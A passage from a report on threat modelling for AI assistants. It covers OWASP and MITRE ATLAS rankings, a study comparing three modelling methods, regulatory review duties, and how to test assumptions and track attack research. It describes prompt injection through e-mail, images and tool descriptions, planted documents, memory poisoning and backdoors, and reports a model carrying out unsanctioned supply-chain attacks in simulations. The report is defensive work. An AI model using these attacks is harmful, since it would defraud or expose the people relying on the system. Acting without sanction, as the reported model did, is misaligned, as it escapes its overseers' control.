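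But the low count could have other causes. Attackers may rarely have tried prompt injection, or victims may not have noticed it. An employee who receives a false but plausible summary of an e-mail has no reason to suspect an injection. The way the classifiers sort incidents could also lower the count. When a hidden instruction makes an assistant leak confidential documents, the incident fits prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency equally well. If reports mostly describe the damage and not how it began, incidents caused by prompt injection will be counted under the categories that describe their consequences.

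People close to the project also disagree about how well the defences work. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign that defences are working. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the same article that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be right if the protection comes from limits around the model rather than from the model's ability to detect attacks. Testing OWASP's explanation would require counting failed attempts as well as successful ones, or comparing similar systems with strong and weak defences.

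Strong defences can't explain why an attack rarely appears in public records if few teams defend against it. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. If such attacks are rare in public records, attackers may not have needed the method yet, or investigators may not have checked the files for hidden instructions.

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern from prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in recorded incidents, and it finished seventh overall. Many of these incidents may be ordinary model errors, but a planted document could lead to an identical report. If an employee pays the wrong account because of the false Halden Freight note, the company may conclude that its assistant made a mistake. The company would record an attack only if someone traced the answer back to the note, and the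 note to whoever added it.

Neither the vote nor the incident data can reveal an attack class that nobody has recognised, because practitioners vote on risks they know and a classifier sorts reports into existing categories. A backdoor whose trigger has never appeared produces no reports. The ranking can help a team decide which known risks to deal with first, but a low position on the list, or absence from it, is very weak evidence that an attack is unlikely.

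### What ATLAS's grades and counts measure

In September 2025 MITRE began to give each ATLAS technique a maturity level, which records the evidence that the technique works:

- Feasible means that researchers have made it work in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

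PromptRiskDB's *RAG Poisoning*, which reproduces ATLAS data, gives retrieval poisoning the maturity level "demonstrated". Memory poisoning is harder to grade. PromptRiskDB gives the same level to AI Agent Context Poisoning as a whole, but *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned wiki page, reports that Microsoft confirmed the memory version in real use in February 2026. Microsoft found the "Summarize with AI" prompts in use but did not report how many worked. Whether that counts as "realized" depends on whether a self-promoting business is a threat actor and whether an attempt is enough. A team that copies a maturity level into its threat model should therefore also record the case behind it and the date.

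The levels describe the evidence about a technique in general, so a team still has to judge the likelihood and damage for its own system. GTKlondike's rule of leaving out attacks known only from academic research would remove every ATLAS technique now at the "feasible" level. The ATLAS website makes this easy with a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. Filtering is a reasonable way to decide what to work on this month, but a team that deletes the feasible techniques from its threat model may not notice when one moves up a level.

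ATLAS has grown quickly. It had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in October 2021, according to MITRE (2021), and 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques by September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for the November 2025 release, an increase of 27% in about two months. Later totals are less certain, because the unsigned wiki also gives 84 for the February 2026 release, but Vectra AI reports that this release added more.

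*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the project behind much of this growth. MITRE and a group of companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies in a phase that ended in April 2026. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases, so it can now include a new attack much sooner than OWASP, whose last two editions were about 21 months apart.

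These counts don't measure how many new kinds of attack have appeared, because MITRE also divides and renames existing techniques. Of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques it added in September 2025, four cover discovering an agent's configuration and three cover poisoning an agent's context. In the same release, it renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. A team comparing an old threat model with the current catalogue will find many unfamiliar names, some of them for attacks it has already considered.

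A listed technique may also come with little advice on how to stop it. In PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS, the record for retrieval poisoning has no mitigations, and the one for context poisoning has only one. A team will have to look elsewhere for ways to stop these attacks.

### Three methods on one company's system

A team can learn from a public list which attacks affect AI systems in general, but it also needs a threat-modelling method to find where those attacks could happen in its own system. Threat-modelling methods for generative AI have been tested little in real companies. For *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched the research literature in June 2025 and found 337 candidate papers. Eight remained after screening, and only four of those dealt with generative AI rather than older kinds of machine learning.

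The researchers chose three methods, all from 2024:

- The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework groups assets under data, model, environment and process, and gives a list of STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs, and has a predefined set of attack categories for each.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific assets, such as prompts and pre-trained models, to the data-flow diagram. Its software then suggests threats, drawing on ATLAS and another OWASP resource, the AI Exchange.

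The researchers applied each method to a system provided by a small or medium-sized company. It reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments, checks them, and writes market reports tailored to each customer. A diagram of the system showed 10 processes, 3 of them assisted by a language model, as well as 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. An outside supplier provided the model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The researchers focused on the processes that used AI and the data flows in and out of them, then compared the threats each method found with OWASP's 2025 list.

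| OWASP 2025 category | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
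| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AIaaS framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four each. All three methods missed excessive agency and supply chain, which rank third and fourth in OWASP's newer list. The AIaaS framework also omitted prompt injection, which many other threat models focus on, so it missed three of the current top four risks.

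All three methods covered poisoning, but the AIaaS framework did so only loosely. Its list includes model poisoning but not data poisoning. The researchers placed data poisoning under STRIDE's tampering category, treating it as data that somebody manipulates on its way into the system. An analyst who thinks of tampering this way might encrypt the connection or check that a file hasn't changed since it was sent, but neither would stop a customer from e-mailing a PDF that contained false figures from the start. A "yes" in the table means that the method would lead a team to write something about poisoning, but the entry might not describe the right attack.

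The methods covered poisoned data that arrives through the system's own data flows, such as e-mails and customer records. But Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of the three offered a way to represent supply-chain elements specific to generative AI, such as third-party machine-learning libraries, or a catalogue of threats to them. A team using any of these methods could therefore analyse poisoning at length without asking who had trained or altered the model before the team received it.

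None of the methods would have prompted the team to consider excessive agency either. For the company assistant, this means asking whether it needs to be able to send e-mail at all, and whether an employee should approve each message. Such limits are one of the team's most useful defences.

The table shows almost nothing about how well the methods cover attacks involving retrieval, memory or images. The researchers marked vector and embedding weaknesses as not applicable to this system, so they did not test whether any method would find a poisoned document store. OWASP's 2025 list had no separate category for memory or images, so a method could get a "yes" for prompt injection by considering only the text of an e-mail, even though the system also reads PDFs, which can contain images and hidden text. A fairer test would score each of the newer attacks separately.

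### What the developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the three analyses and rated each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including how well it found threats specific to generative AI and how little effort it would take to use regularly. It was the only one of the three with supporting software. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving human behaviour, such as trusting the model's output too readily.

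The developers consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One wrote: "Prompt injection was a real eye-opener. Data poisoning too—silent and sneaky." Prompt injection had topped every edition of OWASP's list, and training-data poisoning had been on it since 2023, but a developer building a product on a language model could evidently still be surprised by both.

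ADMIn scored lower than the other two for finding threats relevant to the system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest this may be because one of its three areas, attacks on the model, seemed to have little relevance to a company that doesn't develop its own models. If so, the developers assumed, like the company assistant's team, that a model from a supplier is sound. They may have marked ADMIn down for raising a threat they had dismissed too quickly.

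When asked what would make them adopt a method, the developers mentioned templates, short training sessions, clear ownership, and a link to the system they already use to track their work. These would not add attacks to a method's catalogue, but the catalogue's coverage matters only if teams use the method.

The study was small, covering one system and one team. The developers rated the methods after reading about the results, but didn't use the methods themselves. The researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP categories and left a category blank when the match was unclear, which may have made coverage look worse than it was. They didn't run ordinary STRIDE on the same system for comparison, or ask an experienced analyst to work without a method. The results therefore show gaps in three particular methods, but not whether those methods are better than what a team would otherwise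 do.

### Covering assets and covering attacks

A team can examine every part of its diagram and still miss attacks. Two different fractions are involved:

- Asset coverage = parts of the system that the team examined ÷ parts in the diagram
- Attack coverage = attacks that the team listed ÷ attacks that can reach the system

If a team's diagram has 20 elements and the team has examined 19, its asset coverage is 95%. Nobody can calculate its attack coverage, because the total number of attacks that can reach the system includes some that nobody has discovered. OWASP's ten categories are a substitute for that unknown total, and they changed in August 2026.

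ThreatFinderAI treats a pre-trained model as an asset, so the model can appear in the diagram and count as examined. Yet in this study the method produced no threat in the supply-chain category, which covers what may have happened to that model before the company received it. Similarly, GTKlondike's diagram included document stores, but the list of threats did not include a planted document.

Two earlier studies of STRIDE, cited by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, support this. One found that analysts using STRIDE tended to overlook threats. The other found that written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking whether an analysis was complete. A diagram shows where data goes, but usually not who wrote it, whether it is true, or whether a model will treat it as an instruction.

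The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, has created an entry point that is easy to miss. Whoever provides a tool also writes a description of what it does and when to use it, and the model reads this description before deciding whether to call the tool. An attacker who writes or alters the description can therefore put an instruction into the model's input. On a data-flow diagram, an e-mail tool looks like something the model sends data to, so a team could examine every message the model sends to it and never consider the description.

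The lists cover this attack only indirectly. Akto, a security company, points out that ATLAS has no technique named after MCP and spreads the relevant risks across broader entries, such as Tool Definitions and AI Agent Tool Invocation. The unsigned wiki also lists the technique "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", which covers much the same attack without naming the protocol. A team that searched ATLAS for "MCP" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that MITRE had not covered the problem. It would do better to search for what the attacker does, in this case supplying a tool that the model trusts.

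## When should a threat model be reviewed, and what happens in a review?

Suppose the company's team wrote its threat model in early 2025 and hasn't opened it since. OWASP has published a new edition of its list, MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and the assistant has started reading photographed invoices. The team needs a rule for when to review the threat model and a review procedure that goes beyond rereading it.

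### Fixed dates and events

A team can review its threat model on fixed dates, or whenever something relevant happens. Fixed dates help with changes that nobody notices at the time. For example, employees may slowly get into the habit of saving outside attachments to the shared store. Attacks can also become more likely gradually. Google's count of malicious injections rose by about a third over one winter, and there was no particular day on which a team should have reacted. But a fixed date can come too late. If the company reviews its threat model every January and turns on image input in February, the assistant will read images for eleven months before anyone considers what they might contain.

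An event-driven review can happen before the new input goes live if somebody tells the team about it. But the event often happens elsewhere in the company or outside it. For example, an administrator turns on a setting, another department connects its ticket system to the document store, or the supplier replaces the model without changing the product's name. It therefore makes sense to use event-driven reviews for speed and scheduled reviews to catch changes the team missed. At a scheduled review, the team can list every change since the last one and identify any that should have prompted a review but didn't.

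| Event | Example at the company | What the team checks again |
|---|---|---|
| New input type | The assistant starts to read photographed invoices | Whether the filter examines everything the model receives |
| New data source | A program starts copying support tickets into the document store | Who can write to the source, and whose answers it can affect |
| Fine-tuning | The company trains the model on past conversations | Who wrote the conversations, and how to remove bad ones |
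| Change of model or supplier | The supplier retires the version in use | The supplier's answers about training and audits, and all earlier test results |
| New tool or permission | The assistant can now edit calendars | What an attacker could do with the tool, and who wrote its description |
| Incident | The assistant gives an employee a wrong account number | Where the answer came from, and whether the same route exists elsewhere |
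| Relevant attack paper | Researchers poison the memory of a similar assistant | Whether the conditions of the experiment hold at the company |

A change of model is easy to overlook because the system diagram stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A company that switched models to get better answers could also get different misbehaviour, which its old test results would not reveal. The company can ask its supplier for advance notice of model changes and for a versioned interface, which would let it stay on one version until it chooses to move.

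Incidents can be hard to recognise. An answer based on a planted falsehood looks like an ordinary mistake, so the team could treat any wrong answer about money or access as a possible attack until somebody has traced its source. The team could also look at other organisations' incidents. AISI, which has thought harder about dangerous models than most organisations, published a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its routine cyber tests. In October 2026 it described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

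### What official texts require or advise

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to follow the Code and "should" for recommendations. It only recommends scheduled reviews: "Threat modelling should include regular reviews and updates". But it requires a review after a change, when an organisation must use threat modelling to deal with any new risks "when a new setting or configuration option is implemented or updated", whether the system is still in design or already running. The Code sets no interval, although it advises developers to include a suggested review frequency in their documentation.

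Several of its other provisions work as review triggers. Organisations must re-run evaluations on a released model they intend to use. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A developer that finds a threat it can't resolve must tell the organisations that run the system, so they can add it to their own threat models.

These triggers don't include the publication of a new attack, so a team would have to rely on its regular reviews to consider one. The Code does require organisations to keep their security training up to date, for instance when substantial new AI threats emerge. It also tells teams to model a narrow selection of attacks: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The last two extract information about the training data. The Code's definition of data poisoning covers only training datasets, so it excludes the planted note about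 Halden Freight. The Code's introduction does mention indirect prompt injection, and one provision requires developers to manage the risk of functions that a system doesn't need, for example when a product uses a multimodal model but takes only one type of input.

The glossary contradicts the main text by defining threat modelling as something that happens during a system's "design and development phases". Limiting it to those phases lets threat models go out of date.

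The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based a technical specification on the Code in April 2025, then turned the specification into a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which it adopted on 8 December 2025. The standard repeats the Code's provisions on threat modelling almost word for word, including the narrow glossary entry. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not make the standard law, but a customer could make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

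The standard also doesn't give a team a new source of attacks, because both versions refer readers to OWASP and MITRE for threats. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, John Sotiropoulos, who wrote the Code's implementation guide, also co-leads OWASP's list for LLM applications.

American guidance is weaker on updating threat models. NIST's voluntary guidance, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), gives threat modelling and similar methods high priority and recommends including poisoned training data and supply-chain attacks. It lists updating the analysis only as a "consideration", the level below a recommendation: "Consider periodic risk modeling updates for future AI model versions and derivatives". The guidance covers building a model into other software but not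 running the finished system, even though the system's document store and memory mostly fill up after launch.

The draft of NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a general framework for secure software, comes closer to a usable rule. It suggests reviewing all security requirements "at least annually", and sooner after new requirements, a major vulnerability or a major incident. However, this is given as an example of good practice, and the example doesn't mention threat models by name. NIST released the draft on 17 December 2025 and planned a final version by the end of March 2026.

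Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is the only law among these texts, and it covers only high-risk systems. As published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure "throughout their lifecycle". Their defences must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The article also requires, more generally, resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its output, which could cover a planted document. It doesn't mention threat modelling or set a review interval, but a provider that never updated its analysis would find it hard to show that a system stayed secure throughout its lifecycle.

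These duties do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the matching parts of the Act. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, so following the ETSI standard does not give a company this presumption.

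An assistant that answers staff questions and sends e-mail is probably not high-risk. That could change if the personnel department started using it to sort job applications, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk use. The team's list of review triggers should therefore include new uses of a system, even when the system itself hasn't changed.

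### Why frequent reviews can't make up for a slow source

A team might review its threat model more often, but the benefit depends on how quickly the team hears about new attacks. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose λ relevant attacks appear each year and the team reviews its threat model every T years. It learns about attacks from a public list that adds each one d years after publication. An attack therefore goes unreviewed for d years before it reaches the list, and then until the next review, which is T/2 years away on average. Multiplying the yearly rate by the average wait gives the average number of published attacks that the team has not yet reviewed:

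N = λ(T/2 + d)

The table uses λ = 4.

| Reviews | List adds attacks after three months | Team hears of attacks after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3.0 | 2.15 |
| Quarterly | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Constant | 1.0 | 0.15 |

With the slower source, moving from yearly to quarterly reviews halves the backlog. But even a team that reviewed its threat model continuously would always be one attack behind, because it can't review an attack it hasn't heard of. To get the backlog down to 0.15, the team has to deal with each attack about two weeks after publication. A fast source also helps little by itself, since a team that hears of attacks within two weeks but acts on them once a year still has about two waiting.

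Some lists take longer than three months to add a new attack. OWASP's list for LLM applications added memory poisoning about three and a half years after Greshake and colleagues' paper described it. If every attack took that long, even constant reviews would leave 14 attacks missing from the threat model.

The rate λ may also rise as AI models take on original security research. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. The test didn't cover attacks on language models, but an AI agent had already devised the central idea of the neuron-editing attack in February 2026. If λ doubled to 8, a team that had moved from yearly to quarterly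 reviews would again have a backlog of three.

The formula treats all attacks as equally important and assumes that the team recognises the relevant ones. It also leaves out unpublished attacks, which no review schedule can catch.

### Redrawing the system and testing its assumptions

A review should start from the running system, because the old diagram shows what the team believed when they drew it. The company's team could take one real request and print everything the model received: developer instructions, the employee's question, fetched passages, memory entries, tool descriptions, and any images. For each piece, the team asks who could have written it. If nobody knows, the diagram lacks a data flow or an external entity. The team might discover this way that another department has been copying customers' support tickets into the document store since the summer.

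The team then tries to disprove each written assumption. It can often do so without an attack, by planting a harmless made-up fact and checking where it appears. To test whether only staff can affect the document store, someone opens a support ticket from an outside address saying that the third-floor coffee machine is called Bertram. The next day, an employee asks the assistant for the machine's name. If the assistant answers "Bertram", an outsider's text can reach an employee's answer, and the assumption is false.

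The team can test the memory by putting a similar fact in an e-mail and checking afterwards whether the assistant saved it. It can test the filter with a photograph of a written sentence, checking whether the model can read the sentence aloud even though the filter's log shows no trace of it. One positive result disproves an assumption, but a negative result is much weaker evidence because the system may not have fetched that ticket that day.

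The team can't use this method to test the assumption that the model is sound, so it records the supplier's answers and the questions they leave unanswered.

### Matching attacks to the system

Next, the team checks which known attacks could reach the redrawn system. There is too much research to read for every review. For *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) started with 2,217 references and kept 198 that proposed attacks or defences. They note that it has become hard to track so many threats and identify which apply to a particular system.

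They therefore sort threats by how a system uses its model. They distinguish six use cases: a foundation model, a fine-tuned model, a chatbot, a model built into another application, an agent, and a RAG system. They also consider seven design choices, including where the input comes from and what the model can access. The company assistant is a chatbot, a RAG system, and an agent at once, so it faces the threats to all three. The table applies four of the design choices to it.

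| Design choice | The company assistant | Attacks to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the input | Staff, e-mail senders, and customers who open tickets | Injection through text and images |
| Provenance of the data | A supplier trained the model, and many people fill the store | Backdoors and planted documents |
| Access to resources | It can read mailboxes and send e-mail | Theft of documents, and fraud in an employee's name |
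| Continuous learning | Nobody retrains the model, but its memory carries text between sessions | Memory poisoning |

If the same model ran a public chatbot with no documents, memory or tools, planting a file in the company's store would achieve nothing, and a successful injection could do little more than spoil the attacker's own conversation. A backdoor in the model would still threaten both systems, although it could do less damage through the chatbot. If the company later fine-tuned the model on employees' conversations, the last row would change, because everyone who talks to the assistant could be a source of poisoned training data.

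The team can draw a grid of entry points and attack classes to avoid skipping combinations. The assistant has at least six entry points: employees' questions, e-mail with its attachments, the document store, the memory, tool descriptions, and the model as delivered. With five attack classes (text injection, multimodal injection, retrieval poisoning, memory poisoning and data poisoning), that makes 30 pairs. The team can dismiss many of them with a one-line note, but it shouldn't leave their cells empty, because a later reader couldn't tell whether somebody ruled the attack out or nobody thought of it.

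The team may dismiss some cells too quickly because the link between the attack and the entry point isn't obvious. For example, a phrase in an e-mail could trigger a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, and a URL that fills in the employee's prompt can cause memory poisoning, just as outside content can. Each cell also covers only one entry point, so the team should follow a single piece of outside text, such as an e-mail attachment, through every part of the system it can reach.

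### Records and tests

Every assumption and threat kept after the review needs an owner, evidence and an expiry date. The owner should be a named person who can change the relevant part of the system, since a security analyst can't decide who may edit the finance department's records. The evidence could be a test result, a supplier's letter or a published experiment, recorded with its date and the version of the model. After the expiry date, the team treats the assumption as false until somebody checks it again.

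Some evidence expires when an event occurs, such as the release of a new model version, rather than on a set date. A supplier's audit of one version gives the company little information about the next. Decisions to accept a threat should expire too. NIST's draft framework similarly suggests revisiting earlier decisions about vulnerabilities, especially where a developer chose another mitigation over a software update.

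The team then turns each threat it accepts as real into a test it can repeat after every change. For the planted note, it could keep a separate test store with legitimate records for an invented supplier and one false notice of new bank details. The test passes if the assistant points out the conflict and tells the employee to confirm with the supplier. A test of the assistant's memory would run two sessions. The first would include an e-mail containing a harmless false fact, and the second would include a question that depends on that fact.

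Because a model can respond differently each time, one run isn't enough to test an attack. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 4% chance of failing in all of 30 independent runs, but for one that works one time in fifty, the chance is about 55%. So 30 test runs can easily miss the second attack, even though an outsider who sent the company a hundred e-mails would probably succeed with it.

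Fixed tests are best at catching a defence that has stopped working, for instance after a change of model. They are poor at showing that a defence is strong, because attackers adapt. SnapGuard did far worse against rewritten pop-ups than against fixed ones. The UK government's Code recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the system. Such testers can at least write attacks that the team didn't think of.

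### The company assistant after its review

The table shows how the team's four assumptions might change. The owners, findings and dates are illustrative.

| Before | After | Evidence | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is sound as supplied | The model may contain a backdoor that neither the supplier nor the company has found, so an employee must approve every outgoing e-mail | The supplier's written answers about the version in use | Head of purchasing | With the next model version, or after 12 months |
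| Documents in the company store can be trusted | Anyone whose text reaches the store can affect answers, so payment details come only from records that the finance department controls | A test fact in a customer's ticket appeared in an employee's answer | Finance systems manager | With the next data source, or after 6 months |
| Nothing harmful carries over between sessions | Memory can carry false facts, so the assistant saves nothing from sessions in which it has read outside content, and asks before saving anything from a pre-filled prompt | The memory's contents after test sessions | Lead developer | With any change to the memory, or after 6 months |
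| Hostile instructions arrive as text that a filter can inspect | Images can carry instructions, so the system runs OCR on the copy that the model receives, and voice input is off. Some images will still get through | Test pictures, including one that OCR could not read | E-mail security manager | With the next input type or model, or after 3 months |

The new assumptions are longer than the old ones because each now states what could still go wrong and which restriction limits the damage. A later reader can therefore tell what would happen if somebody removed that restriction. If the company decided that approving every e-mail was too slow, for example, a reader could see from the first row that it was giving up its main protection against a backdoor. The first row also has the weakest evidence, because the team relies on the supplier's word for it but could test the other three itself.

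The review also changes the diagram. The trust boundary around the document store no longer separates the company from the outside world, because customers' tickets are now inside it. The team could move the tickets to a separate store, or draw a new boundary between the store and the model and check passages as they cross it. Neither change would help much against a false statement in a document that an employee added, so the team would still need the rule about finance records.

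### Cost and box-ticking

Reviews take time that people could spend building or fixing things, and official texts treat this as a legitimate concern. The UK government's Code allows organisations to weigh the cost of controls against their tolerance for risk, and Booth and colleagues list cost and feasibility among the factors in deciding which practices to adopt.

Most event-driven reviews can be small. A new entry point adds one row of five pairs to the grid, and the team can leave most of the other 30 pairs alone. A new model affects every row, but much of that work is rerunning tests. Turning off an unused input removes a row, which shortens every later review.

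Read literally, though, the Code's requirement covers every new or updated setting, and a team that adjusts its assistant's instructions every week can't hold a review each time. It would help if the change request asked whether the change affects who can write into the model's input, what the model can do, or who supplies the model. If the answer is no, the team logs the change without a review. The developers who rated the three threat-modelling methods wanted this sort of link to the system that already tracks their work. This screening can miss a change that needs a review, because the person filling in the form may not realise that a new import job lets strangers write into the model's input.

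A more serious objection is that scheduled reviews turn into box-ticking, where somebody opens the document each year and changes only the date. An auditor can easily verify that a review took place but not that anyone thought about the threat model, so a rule requiring "regular" reviews may produce little more than new dates. It may even do harm if managers take a recent date as a sign that the system is safe. Booth and colleagues seem to have had a similar worry about their own guidance, which they describe as "not a checklist to follow".

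Only scheduled reviews can catch events that nobody reported, so it is better to keep the schedule and require results that a team can't produce without looking at the system. These could include the printed input from a recent request, the outcome of an attempt to disprove each assumption, and a list of changes since the last review. Somebody who didn't write the threat model should take part, because those who wrote it are likely to find their old reasoning convincing. A team could still fake these results, but that would take nearly as much work as doing the review.

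The team can also use review results to decide how often to schedule reviews. If a scheduled review finds several changes that should have triggered an earlier review, the triggers aren't working, and the team should fix them and meet more often until they work. If several reviews in a row find nothing, and the printed inputs and test results show that people really looked, the team can reasonably wait longer before the next one.

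## How can a team follow attack research and decide what matters?

The company's team could ask one person to follow attack research and pass on what matters, but nobody could read all of it.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, collected 932 papers on attacks against language models, up to 10 April 2026. Of these, 863 described at least one attack on a model in use, rather than on its training. There were 45 such papers from 2023, 194 from 2024, 365 from 2025, and 259, or about 18 a week, from the first hundred days of 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers drew on an existing database that contained only 8 of 26 relevant papers cited in another survey. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a lower count for 2023 to 2025, with more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences.

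Much of this work repeats known attacks. The papers in Iyer and colleagues' collection mention attacks 6,366 times, but only about 18% of those mentions refer to an attack the paper itself introduced. Attack names are also inconsistent. GCG, a well-known method that automatically searches for strings that make a model ignore its safety training, appears under 29 different names. Searching for an entry point and a mechanism, such as "false documents in a retrieval store", therefore makes more sense than searching for an attack's name.

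### What each source offers

The table lists the main sources, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Source | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints (papers posted before peer review) | New mechanisms, with methods and measurements | Whether anyone uses the attack |
| Posts by researchers and AI laboratories | Demonstrations on named products, and some incidents at the laboratories | Incidents they haven't noticed or choose not to publish |
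| Security companies' research | Attacks on live websites and in customers' e-mail | How common the attacks are, and those the company's tools can't detect |
| Vulnerability records | Flaws in particular versions of software | Weaknesses that don't come from faulty code |
| Incident databases | Harm that has already happened | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| ATLAS releases, monthly | Techniques with stable definitions, cases and some mitigations | Attacks that MITRE hasn't yet analysed |
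| OWASP's exploit round-ups, roughly quarterly | A short selection of recent cases | Everything the editors left out |

Teams usually track flaws in conventional software through vulnerability records. The main public catalogue gives each flaw a CVE number, which a team can match against the software it runs. A flaw that let a malicious link take over a computer running the personal agent OpenClaw received a CVE number. But Tech Jacks Solutions, which runs a cybersecurity news page, describes another OpenClaw weakness that has no CVE number, in which a spoofed e-mail could make the agent read its stored passwords and send them out. The agent was working as designed, so there was no flaw to record. A team that followed only CVEs would miss most prompt injection for the same reason.

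OWASP describes its round-ups as selective, and the one for the second quarter of 2026 covers six cases. The next covers July to September, so a case from early July would have been about three months old when that period ended. Entries may also need checking. OWASP (2025) files an attack through hidden instructions in tool descriptions under "LLM02: Indirect Prompt Injection", although LLM02 meant sensitive information disclosure in the list current at the time.

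The round-ups also mix attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, one of the main cases in early 2026 was a breach of Mexican government agencies, in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to find targets and develop exploits. That matters to the people defending the company's network, but it doesn't show that anyone can attack the company's assistant.

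Every week, a small team could check vulnerability records and its suppliers' notices, and search for new preprints. It could check ATLAS every month and OWASP's round-up when it comes out. If the weekly search found 18 papers, screening them at five minutes each would take an hour and a half.

### Five questions, in order

The person who follows the research can ask the same questions about each item. They can answer the first from the system diagram alone, which should rule out most items, but they may need to run a test to answer the last.

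1. **Can the attack reach this system?** The team looks for an entry point in its diagram and checks whether the assistant can do what the attacker wants. An attack that makes an agent run a program is less of a threat to an assistant that can't run programs.
2. **What access and knowledge does the attacker need?** Sending an e-mail takes almost nothing. Other attacks need a staff login, the model's weights or influence over its training data.
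3. **On which models did it work, and how did the researchers count success?** The team notes the exact model versions, the number of tries per case and any cases that the researchers excluded.
4. **Where has it worked?** It may have worked only in a laboratory, on a realistic system, or in a real attack. As with ATLAS's maturity levels, this helps to set priorities but is a poor reason to reject an item.
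5. **Does an existing defence already stop it?** The team should test this where it can.

A peer-reviewed paper may still leave out details a team needs to repeat its work. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from leading security and software engineering conferences, some on attacks against language models and others on using the models for security work. It found that 73.6% did not identify their models precisely enough for someone else to repeat the work.

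An attack's success rate can differ widely between versions of the same model. Researchers gave models a secret key and tried 16 kinds of attack to make them reveal it. The attacks succeeded in 4.6% of attempts on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on a later version. The researchers also tested compressed copies of the open model CodeLlama, which store each weight in fewer bits. The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of attempts on one 4-bit copy and 58.2% on another from a different distributor. These models are old, but a team today could still wrongly apply a result to "the same model" when its supplier runs a different version.

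The team adds an item if it changes the threat model or its tests. It watches an item that would matter if a named condition changed, and rejects one that can't affect the system or contains nothing new to the team. It writes down the reason for each decision.

### Two items for the company assistant

Suppose a news report on InkJect, which hides text in images, arrives in the same week as Hu and colleagues' paper on poisoned pretraining data. By now the assistant reads photographed invoices, runs OCR on each picture, and needs an employee's approval before it sends an e-mail.

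| Question | InkJect | Poisoned pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reach the assistant? | Yes. Any outsider can e-mail a picture | Perhaps. The model learned from web text, but the assistant can't run the command that the researchers planted |
| What does the attacker need? | An e-mail address, and some trial and error | Hundreds of thousands of documents in the supplier's training data |
| Which models, and how counted? | Four commercial models, with no success rates | Models of up to 4 billion parameters. The highest rate, 92.7%, counts prompts with at least one hit in 32 tries |
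| Where has it worked? | On commercial models, in a security company's demonstration | In a laboratory |
| Does a defence stop it? | Partly. OCR may miss faint or distorted text | Partly. Approval protects outgoing e-mail, but nothing detects the backdoor |
| Result | Added | Watched |

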